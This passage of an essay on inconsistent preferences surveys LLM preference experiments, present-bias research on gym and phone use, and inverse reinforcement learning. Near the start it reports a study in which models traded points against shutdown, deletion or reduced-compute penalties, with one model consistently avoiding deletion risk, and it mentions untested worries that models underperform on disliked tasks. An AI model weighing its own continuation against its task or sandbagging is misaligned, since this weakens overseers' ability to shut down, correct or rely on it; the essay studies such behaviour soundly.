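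*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) reported a much less favorable result. The language models it tested played a game in which they could pick 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. Picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or reduced computing capacity, rated from 0 to 10 in severity. In a sixth version, picking 2 brought free time instead. A model that weighs points against penalties should take the three points when the penalty is mild and give them up when it is severe.

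Across the 48 combinations of eight models and six versions, the researchers found a clear trade-off in five, a weak one in 17 and none in 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro gradually stopped picking 3 as restrictions on its capabilities became more severe. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the three points whenever there was any risk of deletion, but the other penalties had little or no effect on its choices.

These numbers don't contradict the low cycle rates. A model that takes three points whatever the penalty counts as making no trade-off, but its choices fit a simple ranking in which more points are always better. The prompt had told it to maximise its points. There is better evidence of inconsistency in 22 of the combinations, where the share of answers that took the points changed irregularly as the penalty grew. An agent that gives up a point to avoid a penalty of 5 should not accept a penalty of 6 for the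 same point. But the researchers collected 50 answers at each level, and chance alone will produce some ups and downs in samples of that size.

### Choices that change with the character

A language model's preferences can also depend on the persona it adopts. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between tasks, first as the usual helpful assistant and then with prompts that gave them other personas. Gemma's task scores as an evil character correlated at −0.15 with its scores as the assistant, so the two rankings were only weakly related, and in opposite directions.

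The researchers then looked for a pattern in Gemma's internal activity that tracked how much the assistant favoured a task. When they added this pattern to the activity for one task and subtracted it from the activity for the other, Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when they did the reverse. The same pattern predicted the evil character's preferences at 0.24, even though those preferences were nearly unrelated to the assistant's. Gemma seems to use partly the same internal marker for "good" in both roles but attach it to different tasks. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that the model had a further set of preferences beneath all its characters.

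Whether this makes the preferences inconsistent depends on what counts as the agent. The model as a whole has no single ranking, because a few words in the prompt can reverse its choices, but each character may have a consistent one. A trader who could switch the prompt between offers might sell a task to the evil character and buy it back from the assistant for less. If the two characters were separate people, this would be ordinary trade. But if they share one account, it loses money, as the woman with the flat reservations did by dealing with the agency on Sundays and Mondays.

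Preferences that show up in choices may also have little effect elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not write better texts when success would bring about an outcome they had ranked highly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* used models' one-off answers to predict their choices in the last round of a game, when they had no future moves to plan for. The answers and choices differed most consistently on the model's preference about its own payoff, the one we would most expect to matter to its interests.

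Wang and colleagues mention that models might put less effort into tasks they dislike, but these experiments did not test this. They measured which tasks the models chose and did not grade the work.

### Trading with a model

According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, Chadwick and colleagues constructed money pumps against language models in 2025. A pump built from a model's separate answers shows that a profitable series of trades exists in theory. The evidence would be stronger if a model accepted the whole series in one conversation, where it could see what it had already paid and refuse the last swap. None of the experiments described above on tasks, outcomes, investments or penalties took a model through such trades.

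None of them showed a model its own circular choices and invited it to revise them, either. Such an experiment would also need to show the model pairs of answers that already agreed, as a control, as Benjamin and colleagues did with the Cornell students. Otherwise, a model that changes its answer whenever a user questions it would appear to be correcting its mistakes.

*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that no experiment is needed to show that language models are exploitable. It claims that because they work by predicting the next word, their choices must be intransitive, so someone can always take money from them through a series of trades. Even if this argument is right, it doesn't establish how much they would lose. A model whose choices form a cycle in fewer than 1% of sets of options is not ideally rational, but it would often refuse the next swap if a trader had to rely on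 accidental cycles.

A trader can also profit from a model's incoherent *beliefs*, even if the model ranks every task consistently. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns and calculated the profit that someone betting at those odds could guarantee. In one example, a model gave two adjacent ranges of returns probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave the combined range a probability of 0.8167. Someone who buys a bet on each narrow range and sells a bet on the combined range gains 0.0334 whatever happens, or about 1.1% of the total stake. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Nobody placed these bets, and the profits serve only as a measure of incoherence. Mr. S.'s problem is different, since he could lose his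 money even if all his probabilities were flawless.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 related events in one prompt, the guaranteed profit almost disappeared. Seeing related questions together might also make a model's preferences more consistent, but their experiment tested only beliefs.

Newer models may behave differently from most of those in these studies. The most capable models in the task experiments were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Mikaelson and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and older models, and Mazeika and colleagues used models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced all of these. Andrews and Sarkar included some of the successors, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but those models also have newer versions. If the trend on the Quora questions has continued, today's models choose in circles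 less often, though the results on the work tasks give little reason to be confident of that.

### Whose loss it is

The models in the task experiments lost nothing by choosing in circles, because nothing carried over from one choice to the next. A model that picked fungi over printers, printers over weddings and weddings over fungi had only answered three separate questions. Circular preferences can do harm only if something carries over between choices, such as money, time or unfinished work. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens for a project and uses 5,000 each time it switches to a task it prefers. If it goes round a circle of three tasks twice, it has used 30,000 tokens on switching and is back at the task it started with.

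The loss usually falls on someone other than the model. Buchanan and Foster point out that a trader who exploits a model's inconsistent preferences takes wealth from the person who delegated the decision to it. That person has acted against her own interests if she knew about the inconsistency and delegated anyway, but more often she has a false belief about the model. The model's own interests may not be involved.

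Whether a model has interests depends on which account of well-being is correct. If only pleasure and pain matter, a system without experiences has no interests, however consistent its choices are. If satisfying desires matters, it might have interests, provided that its dispositions to choose amount to desires. Mikaelson and colleagues chose penalties such as deletion and restricted capabilities because writers on AI welfare had suggested that these could harm a system with goals. Wang and colleagues use "preference" only to describe behaviour and take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status. The persona results complicate any account based on desires, since it is unclear whether the desires would belong to the model or to the character it is playing.

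We can avoid most of this dispute by asking only whether a system ends up with something it would reject in a direct choice against what it had before. The imagined model that goes from $3,100 to $2,900 fails this test if it picks the larger sum whenever it sees the two side by side, in either order and in every role. Failing shows a defect in how the model pursues what it is disposed to choose, but not that the model is worse off in a way that should concern anyone for its sake.

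## Gym contracts and phone use: present bias and people's beliefs about it

The student who goes to too many parties makes both errors, since he wants different things before the party and on the night and doesn't realise it. Economists describe such people with two numbers, one for the conflict between their preferences and one for their belief about that conflict, and have tried to measure both.

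### Two numbers for two errors

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give the example of a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, nearly everyone would choose the seven hours, but when 1 April arrives, most people would put the work off. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this tendency present bias.

In their model, the value of a plan today is

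u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …),

where u₀ is how good or bad today will be, u₁ is the same for tomorrow, and so on. The discount factor δ represents ordinary impatience, which makes each further day count slightly less than the one before. It causes no conflict, because it treats any two neighbouring days alike whenever someone asks. The other factor, β, reduces the weight of everything that isn't happening now. If β is below 1, a person's plans and later choices can disagree.

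Suppose δ is 1, so that only β matters. In February, the seven hours count as 7β and the eight hours as 8β, so she prefers the seven. On 1 April, the seven hours count in full while the eight still count as 8β, so she postpones the work if β is below 7/8.

A second number, β̂ ("beta-hat"), is the value she believes her β will have in the future. A naive person thinks her bias will be gone by then, so her β̂ is 1. A sophisticated person knows exactly how biased she will be, so her β̂ equals β. People in between know they will be biased but underestimate how much. A β below 1 makes preferences inconsistent, and a β̂ above β is a mistaken self-model.

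Suppose a woman is thinking of joining a gym. Each visit takes 10 units of effort on the day and brings 16 units of better health later. Her β is 0.5, and δ is still 1. When she thinks about next week, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so she compares 16 with 10 and wants to go. On the day, the effort counts in full but the benefit counts as only 0.5 × 16 = 8, so she stays at home.

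The gym charges 20 for a month's membership or 4 for a single visit, and it bills for either at the end of the month. She would like to go eight times. If her β̂ is 1, she expects to do so, and because eight single visits would cost 32, she buys the membership. She then never goes but still owes 20.

If her β̂ is 0.5, she foresees this and doesn't join, which saves her the 20, but she still doesn't go to the gym. She would pay for a contract that forced her to go. In advance, each visit seems worth 6 more than the effort, so for eight visits she would agree to pay anything less than 48 at the end of the month.

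### Members who stay at home

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied three years of records from three New England gyms, covering every visit by 7,752 members. At two of the gyms, a member could pay $70 to $85 a month, pay ten times the monthly fee for a year, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled, but the annual contract expired at the end of the year.

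Members who paid the full monthly price went to the gym an average of 4.36 times a month in their first six months, so each visit cost them about $17. Four in five would have saved money with ten-visit passes. Over a whole membership, the average monthly member spent $1,423, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes.

Some of them may have overpaid on purpose, because a flat fee makes each further visit free, which makes it easier to go. Suppose the effort of a visit is only 7 for the woman in the example. If each visit adds 4 to her bill, on the day she values going at 0.5 × (16 − 4) = 6, so she stays at home. With a membership she values it at 0.5 × 16 = 8, so she goes. If she knows this, she would be wise to join even at 40 a month, which works out at 5 a visit instead of 4.

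But other evidence suggests that many members overestimated how often they would go. DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall and asked the gym-goers among them how many visits they expected to make the next month. They expected 9.5 on average, whereas members of the New England gyms actually went 4.17 times a month. The two groups were different people, but attendance in the gyms' records hardly varied with age, sex or gym, so the gym-goers in the mall probably didn't go twice as often. When the researchers asked all 48 to suppose they would go five times a month, 30 preferred passes to a $70 membership.

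Members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. Present bias alone would not cause such a long delay. Suppose cancelling takes effort worth $10, each day's delay wastes $2.33 and β is 0.7. If a member waits until tomorrow, the effort feels like $7 instead of $10, a gain of $3, while the wasted day feels like a loss of only 0.7 × $2.33 = $1.63. So she waits. If she is naive, she is sure she will cancel tomorrow, but she reasons the same way every day. If she is sophisticated, she realises that she may wait longer than a day. Two wasted days would feel like a loss of $3.26, more than the $3 she gains by waiting, so she delays by one day at most.

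DellaVigna and Malmendier made a more realistic calculation, in which the effort of cancelling varied from day to day and each day's delay cost $1. Sophisticated members would take less than 15 days on average to cancel, even with a β of 0.5. Naive members with a β of 0.7 would take more than 60 days, which is close to the real members' delay.

Several other explanations fit part of the evidence. Forgetful members might cancel late, but forgetfulness doesn't explain why they chose an expensive contract. Pressure from sales staff could explain that choice, though not the optimistic forecasts people gave in the mall. Ignorance of the alternatives doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because one health insurer told its customers that they could pay $6 a visit, and those who took the monthly contract still paid $10.31 on average.

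DellaVigna and Malmendier could not rule out that people overestimate how efficiently they will deal with chores, rather than their future self-control. Such people would still be mistaken about their own future behaviour, but not about β.

### Predicted and actual work

Experiments can measure β and β̂ more directly, because researchers can ask the same person to plan, predict and choose. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 participants decide over seven weeks how many transcription tasks to do at various wages. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for a later date, which implies a β of 0.83. Their predictions hardly reflected this difference, and Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants understood at most 24% of their present bias. Since a person with no present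 bias has a β of 1, the bias is 1 − 0.83 = 0.17, and the estimate implies a β̂ of at least 1 − 0.24 × 0.17 = 0.96.

People knew themselves better in a newer experiment. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, asked online participants to choose and predict how much they would work over three days. On average, participants chose 4.17 more tasks (14%) for a later day than for the same day, and they predicted a difference of 3.09. Depending on the assumptions, this gives a β of 0.70 to 0.79 and a β̂ of 0.80 to 0.88, so participants understood roughly 60% of their bias. About three-quarters correctly predicted the direction of their bias, though not its full size.

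Cerrone and colleagues also measured present bias separately for work and money, which earlier researchers had assumed to involve the same bias. As a group, participants showed almost no present bias about when they were paid. This makes sense because people can save money for later, which they can't do with effort. When the researchers analysed their data under the old assumption, participants seemed even more aware of their present bias, so the assumption probably doesn't explain why Augenblick and Rabin found so little awareness. The shorter interval may explain more of the difference, since participants predicted their choices a day ahead in the newer experiment and a week ahead in the older one.

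Both experiments may underestimate present bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared the choices they made two days in advance with those they made when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when a choice was certain to take effect, as it is when a gym member decides whether to go tonight. Cerrone and colleagues carried out only one randomly drawn choice for each day, so participants knew that any particular choice would probably not count.

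### Limits on phone use

People seem to predict their phone use much better than their gym visits. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants could set a daily limit for each app, which took effect the next day and usually couldn't be overridden immediately. Without being paid to do so, 78% of this group set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the last weeks of the experiment. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks.

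A completely naive person would see no reason to pay for such a limit, so participants must have foreseen some of their trouble. They did not foresee all of it, since those without limits used the apps for 6.1 minutes a day more than they predicted, an error of about 4%. They underestimated their use in every survey, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

Such a small error doesn't prove that people know their own β. The student who ended up at six parties a month could also predict his attendance perfectly, but he saw no problem with his self-control, so he would not have paid anyone to keep him at home. Phone users' demand for limits is better evidence that they knew they had a self-control problem.

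Habit makes the problem larger, because using an app today can make it harder to resist tomorrow, so small lapses add up. In another part of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the payments, and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after they ended and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. The researchers estimate that without self-control problems, people would use these apps for 48 minutes (31%) less a day, though this figure depends on their model of how habits build up and fade.

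Participants correctly predicted that the effects of the payments would last. But those who learned three weeks in advance that they would be paid to cut down on phone use barely cut down early, even though starting early would have made the money easier to earn. The students in the housing lottery similarly knew that friends mattered more than buildings but didn't use that knowledge in their forecasts.

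The averages also hide large differences between people. In *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, the researchers estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They warn that simply offering a limit would probably have had a smaller effect, because their surveys guided people through choosing one. The experiment also took place before short videos became as popular as they are now.

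### Why wanting a commitment is a poor test of self-knowledge

People use commitment devices, such as app limits or binding deadlines, to restrict or penalise their own later choices. According to Cerrone and colleagues, Carrera and colleagues (2022) found that making people more aware of their present bias can *reduce* their demand for these devices, although economists have often treated such demand as proof of sophistication.

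The gym example shows how this could happen. Suppose the woman is already a member, and a friend offers to fine her for each of the eight visits she misses, payable at the end of the month. If the fine is 1, going brings her 16 in health and saves her 1, but on the day she values these at only 0.5 × 17 = 8.5. That is less than the 10 in effort, so she stays at home. If the fine is 5, she values the benefits at 0.5 × 21 = 10.5, so she goes. She needs a fine of more than 4, but whether she realises this depends on β̂.

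| | No fine | Fine of 1 | Fine of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits she expects if β̂ is 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Visits she expects if β̂ is 0.6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Visits she expects if β̂ is 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Visits she makes | 0 | 0 | 8 |

If her β̂ is 0.6, she thinks a fine of 1 will be enough and accepts it. She then misses all eight visits and owes her friend 8. If she had known her β was 0.5, she would have refused that fine and asked for a larger one. If she had been completely naive, she would have seen no point in any fine. So she loses more money than a completely naive woman would, even though she knows more about herself.

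People may also agree to a commitment by mistake, or because they think the researchers want them to. Allcott and colleagues accept that Carrera and colleagues found such effects, but doubt that these effects explain the phone results. Participants in the phone study set limits repeatedly over twelve weeks, whereas Carrera and colleagues offered an unfamiliar contract once. The people who used the limits also tended to report self-control problems in other ways.

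The phone experiment included a second test, of a kind that Carrera and colleagues prefer, in which participants chose between a fixed payment and the bonus for using their phones less. Someone without self-control problems should value the bonus at no more than the money she expects to earn from it, because earning it means giving up something she enjoys. But 24% of participants said they valued it more highly because they wanted an incentive to cut down. By this measure, people thought their self-control problems were larger than their use of the limits suggested.

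### Correcting the belief, or countering the bias

Information can correct β̂. A gym could tell each member how often she came last month and what each visit cost her, and many would presumably cancel or switch to passes, as most of the people in the mall said they would if they expected five visits. But the information wouldn't make anyone exercise more. The woman in the example will go to the gym only if something, such as a fine of 5, changes the choice she faces on the day. Information and commitment work best together, because a person who doesn't know her β may not look for a commitment or may choose one that is too weak.

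Correcting the belief on its own can even leave someone worse off. In an example from *Sophisticated present bias*, an agent with a β of 0.5 can watch an OK film today, worth 6 to him, a good one next week, worth 10, or a great one in two weeks, worth 16. Today these count as 6, 5 and 8, so if he is naive, he plans to wait for the great film. Next week, the good film counts as 10 and the great one as 8, so he watches the good one. If he is sophisticated, he foresees that waiting would get him only the good film, which counts as 5 today, so he watches the OK film now and ends up with 4 less than if he were naive.

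The effect reverses when the task is unpleasant. Suppose the same agent owes a library fine of $10, which will rise to $15 next week and $25 the week after. If he is naive, he plans to pay $15 next week, but puts it off again and ends up paying $25. If he is sophisticated, he knows that he would delay twice, so he pays $10 today. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model of a task that someone has to do exactly once, sophisticated people always do at least as well as naive ones when the cost comes before the reward, but they can do worse when the reward comes first.

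A third remedy is to change the contract so that a wrong belief does less harm. In their first year, gym members with annual contracts also went less often than the price justified, but their contracts expired, and on average they paid about as much as they would have for passes. Gyms have little incentive to encourage contracts that expire. According to DellaVigna and Malmendier, the most profitable contract for customers who overestimate their self-control makes visits cheap, renews automatically and takes some effort to cancel. Of the 97 gyms they surveyed around Boston, 87 offered a monthly contract that renewed automatically.

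### Whether the earlier plan should win

The woman who joins the gym and never goes is worse off by 20, whether we judge by her earlier or her later preferences. When she signs the contract, and on every day that she stays at home, she would rather make no visits and keep the money than make no visits and pay. O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer to rely on comparisons like this one, because they don't require choosing between a person's earlier and later preferences. The eight missed visits are a loss of 48 by the preferences she has in advance, but on each of those days she would rather stay at home. So her mistaken belief clearly harms her, but whether her present bias does depends on which preferences we use.

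When O'Donoghue and Rabin have to choose between a person's conflicting preferences, they side with the planner, asking how she would now want to behave in the future if she were fully informed. Allcott and colleagues similarly say in their 2026 brief that policy should help people follow their long-run preferences. They estimate that self-control problems with social media cost about $20 billion a year in the United States, but note that people can overuse a product and still benefit from it overall.

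One argument for siding with the planner is that the woman agrees with her on most days. On Tuesday, the woman wants to skip that day's visit but still wants to go on Thursday. She favours any given visit on every day except the day of the visit. The philosopher David Gauthier similarly argued that a tempted person should follow the preferences she has about similar choices in the future.

Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, rejects this argument. A person can consistently want to go to the gym on all other days and make an exception today. She might do better in life with a rule against exceptions, but by her preferences today, the best rule allows this exception and no others.

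Thoma's example is someone who streams a television show during her coffee break. At the start, she most wants to watch one episode and then work, but she would rather watch none than two. After one episode, she prefers to watch another. If she foresees this, she watches none, even though she prefers one episode to none at every moment. Edward McClennen, who defends resolute choice, treats this as a failure of cooperation between her earlier and later selves. If she resolved to watch one episode and stuck to it, both selves would get an outcome they prefer to watching none.

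Thoma replies that the comparison with cooperation fails however we understand these selves. If they are like separate people, the later one never agreed to the deal. If they are the same person, she has changed her mind, and it would be odd to hold her to a promise she no longer wants kept when only she could benefit from it. So if rationality means serving one's present preferences well, the planner has no special authority.

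But Thoma thinks we should reject that view of rationality, because a preference can misrepresent what someone cares about. The viewer may care more about finishing her work than about a second episode, even while the credits roll. If so, her preference for another episode is a temporary mistake, and she acts against her own interests if she follows it. The argument favors the planner in this case because the viewer's underlying desires are stable and support the plan. If those desires themselves change, the argument doesn't favor the planner.

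Underlying desires can also support the later choice. Thoma borrows an example from Chrisoula Andreou, in which a well-informed woman resolves to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labour. Her preference during labour may be a better guide to what she cares about than her earlier resolution, and if so, a rule that always favoured the earlier plan would get this case wrong.

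People's plans can also depend on when they make them. In the transcription experiment, Augenblick and Rabin found that people wanted to do 4–12% fewer tasks when asked just after working than when asked just before. They seem to have projected their present tiredness, or freshness, onto the future. The rested planner isn't obviously right, since the tired one has a better idea of what the work is like. Infante and colleagues' objection to the "inner rational agent" applies here too, because treating the rested planner as the real person and the tired one as a distortion assumes that the rested one is right.

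It therefore seems better to seek evidence about each kind of choice than to adopt a general rule. In the phone experiment, people with limits said afterwards that their use was closer to their ideal, and that they lost less sleep and used their phones less mindlessly. People who were paid to cut down also found it easier to concentrate. But neither group became measurably happier, more satisfied with life, or less anxious or depressed. These results support the planner fairly well if a person's interests depend on what she endorses, but much less if they depend on how she feels, at least over a few weeks.

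About 40% of the participants wanted to reduce their phone use by more than a fifth, and about 42% didn't want to change it at all. People in the second group may not have conflicting preferences about their phone use. They don't have to set an optional limit, but a compulsory one would restrict them for the sake of a plan they never made. Even an optional limit favors a person's earlier preferences over her later ones, because she can use it in the morning to overrule what she will want that night.

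## Telling the two errors apart from behaviour alone

In the phone experiment, researchers could ask people what they wanted as well as measure what they did. An AI assistant that picks a person's music or plans their meals may have only a record of their behaviour. If a man smokes every day, the assistant can predict from that record that he will smoke tomorrow, but the record doesn't show whether he wishes he could stop.

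Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's goals from its actions. The usual methods assume that people choose what is best for their goals, apart from random slips, so they treat whatever a person does most often as what she wants most. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that also allows for false beliefs and present bias.

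### Two walks to lunch

The program describes a person by how much she likes each restaurant, which ones she thinks are open, how impatient she is, whether she foresees her own impatience, and how randomly she acts. An outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a higher k means more impatience. Like the β in the gym examples, this discounting can lead her to plan to resist a temptation and then give in when it is close.

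Alice and Beth, two invented walkers, both think a vegetarian café is better for them than doughnuts. One doughnut shop is 2 steps from their starting point, and an identical one is 3 steps away, on the short route to the café. The café is 5 steps away by that route and 7 by a longer one that avoids the doughnuts. Suppose k is 1, lunch at the café is worth 10, and a doughnut is worth 12 at first and −12 one step later.

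| | Value from the start | Value at the door of the farther doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 12/3 − 12/4 = 1 | – |
| Farther doughnut shop | 12/4 − 12/5 = 0.6 | 12 − 12/2 = 6 |
| Café by the short route | 10/6 = 1.67 | 10/3 = 3.33 |
| Café by the long route | 10/8 = 1.25 | – |

Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the short route, but when she reaches the farther doughnut shop she goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, knows that the short route would end in a doughnut, which is worth only 0.6 to her now, so she takes the long route and eats at the café.

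For each combination of the five things, the program calculates how likely the person would be to take that walk, and it gives more weight to the combinations that make the walk likely. Alice's walk makes little sense for a consistent person who knows both shops. If she had wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she had wanted the café more, she would have kept walking. So she is either naive or acting very randomly. Her walk is evidence that she values the café, even though it ended with a doughnut. If she is naive, lunch at the café must be worth more than 6 to her, or she would have headed for the nearer doughnut shop. It must also be worth less than 18, or she would have walked past the farther doughnut shop.

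Beth's walk has another possible explanation, because her route also passes a closed noodle shop. If she thought it was open, she may have been going there and settled for the café. If she knew it was closed, her walk is not evidence of how much she likes noodles. The program keeps both possibilities and links each belief to the matching preference.

### How people explained the same walks

Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain these walks. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew all the restaurants and had chosen the café on two earlier trips. The participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

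Other participants saw a single walk without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. For example, some thought the walker didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, or liked the farther one better. The program gave its three highest scores to the same explanations as people did. It ranked temptation lower because temptation fits Alice's walk only if the café's value falls within a narrow range, such as between 6 and 18.

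In a final experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking Beth's long route. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so. A program that did not allow for present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the long walk as a random slip.

The two percentages in the last experiment make the agreement look stronger than it is. With a margin of error of 7 points, people may have been evenly split. The percentages also measure different things, since one is a level of confidence and the other is the share of people who chose an answer. If 50 people were each 59% confident in the café, all 50 would have chosen it. Because the walkers were invented, they had no real preferences to check the answers against, so the experiments test only whether the program reasons as people do. Evans and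 colleagues also call for a better standard than human judgment.

### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identifies a more basic problem. It divides an agent into a goal and a planner, which is whatever turns the goal into actions, including the agent's biases. An observer sees only the actions, not the goal or the planner that produced them.

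Imagine a poker player who calls with a strong hand and folds with a weak one. All of these explanations fit everything she does.

| Her goal | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To win money | She takes the best action for her goal. |
| To lose money | She takes the worst action for her goal. |
| None | She follows a fixed rule: call with a strong hand, fold with a weak one. |
| To call with strong hands and fold with weak ones, for its own sake | She takes the best action for her goal. |

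Many mixtures are also possible. She might want to win and choose well when her hand is strong, but want to lose and choose badly when it is weak. An observer can take any goal and invent a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. More observations of her choices don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the goal and the planner. A programmer can turn the player who wants to win into the one who wants to lose by adding one minus sign to the goal and another to the planner. The two programs are almost equally long, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

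Simplicity may even favour a false explanation. Every program that fits must reproduce her behaviour. The fixed-rule explanation adds only an instruction to ignore the goal, whereas a realistic account of a human being must also separate her mistakes from her wishes. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to specify how much of each price is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture. Their other results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is the shortest.

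People who watch poker rule out the idea that good players are trying to lose because they already share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The lunch program is also built on such assumptions, since it allows for impatience, ignorance and random slips, but not for a walker who heads for the restaurant she likes least.

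The result applies to the flat-hunter. Her lease could mean that she loves space and chose well, or that she hates commuting and misjudged herself.

### Adding assumptions about how people err

An observer can narrow the possibilities by specifying which mistakes people make. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people look only a limited distance ahead, and that this distance varies with the situation. Its method predicted 64.7% of people's actions in a street-crossing game and 71.8% in a driving game, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method. The goals it inferred were consistent with those from the standard method, so the improvement seems to come from a better account of how people plan. It doesn't prove that either method found the right goals.

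Simulated people allow a stricter test, because the researchers know which biases they have. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who tended to overlook certain objects, then tried to infer these tendencies from the drivers' routes. They could identify a bias about traffic cones more easily than one about parked cars. Hitting a parked car had such serious consequences that drivers usually paid attention to parked cars whatever their bias. An observer may therefore learn least about a bias when the stakes are high enough to suppress it.

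Even if we correctly assume which mistakes someone makes, her behaviour may not reveal what she wants. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone who joins a gym intending to exercise. Joining has a reward of −1, and exercising has a reward of −16 followed by 30 one step later. If she discounts as Alice does and is equally naive, she joins and then goes home. Another naive woman who enjoys being a member, finds exercise mildly unpleasant and gets little from it would also join and go home.

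| | Means to exercise | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1.5 |
| Benefit afterwards | 30 | 1 |
| Value of her plan when she joins | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 1 (she plans to go home) |
| Value of exercising once she is a member | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1.5 + 1/2 = −1 |

Going home without joining is worth 0 to both women, so both join and neither exercises. If they sometimes slip at random, they will slip equally often, because the differences in value are the same. Yet the woman who meant to exercise has paid for nothing, while the other has what she wanted. Without impatience, the first would exercise, since 30 is more than 16, but the other still wouldn't. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is very common. Even an observer who has unlimited observations of a present-biased agent and fully knows its bias generally can't work out what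 it would do without the bias.

Completion dates are no more reliable as evidence. Someone who files her tax return on the last day may be procrastinating, or she may have been waiting for a free afternoon that never came. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) shows that if people become more likely to finish a task as the deadline approaches, their completion times alone are consistent with any degree of present bias, including none, and with people foreseeing their bias either fully or not at all.

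The observer can get a definite answer only by assuming something about how the burden of the task varies from day to day, and the answer depends heavily on that assumption. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, a person had no present bias (a β of 1), but wrong assumptions about this burden produced estimates of β from 0.56 to 0.82. Knowing what she would pay each day to be rid of the task helps. In the same example, five days of such data were of little use, but twenty were enough to estimate β closely.

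People who are still learning pose another difficulty, because their early choices may reflect inexperience instead of preference. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that observers can infer the goals of some learners, but that no method is guaranteed to work for others.

### Asking questions and changing what people know

An assistant could also ask people to predict what they will choose, and ask afterwards whether they regret the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because answering a question is also behaviour. A player who wants to lose and always chooses badly might say she wants to win. To learn anything from answers, the assistant has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This assumption is much weaker than assuming that they choose well, and most of us already make it.

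Changing what someone knows can reveal more than watching her repeat the same choice. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a full house and calls, although Bob has been betting confidently. She may want his money and believe, based on her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If someone shows her that Bob's hand is weaker, she will call if she wants the money and fold if she wants to flatter him.

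This test works only if Alice chooses sensibly given what she knows. With that assumption, economists can separate goals from beliefs in real data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of professional tennis players. The researchers reasonably assumed that servers wanted to win the game, and inferred what servers believed about their chances from the direction of each serve. An observer can also infer a rational agent's goals, up to a constant, by watching it act in two settings where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences, if the observer knows those consequences.

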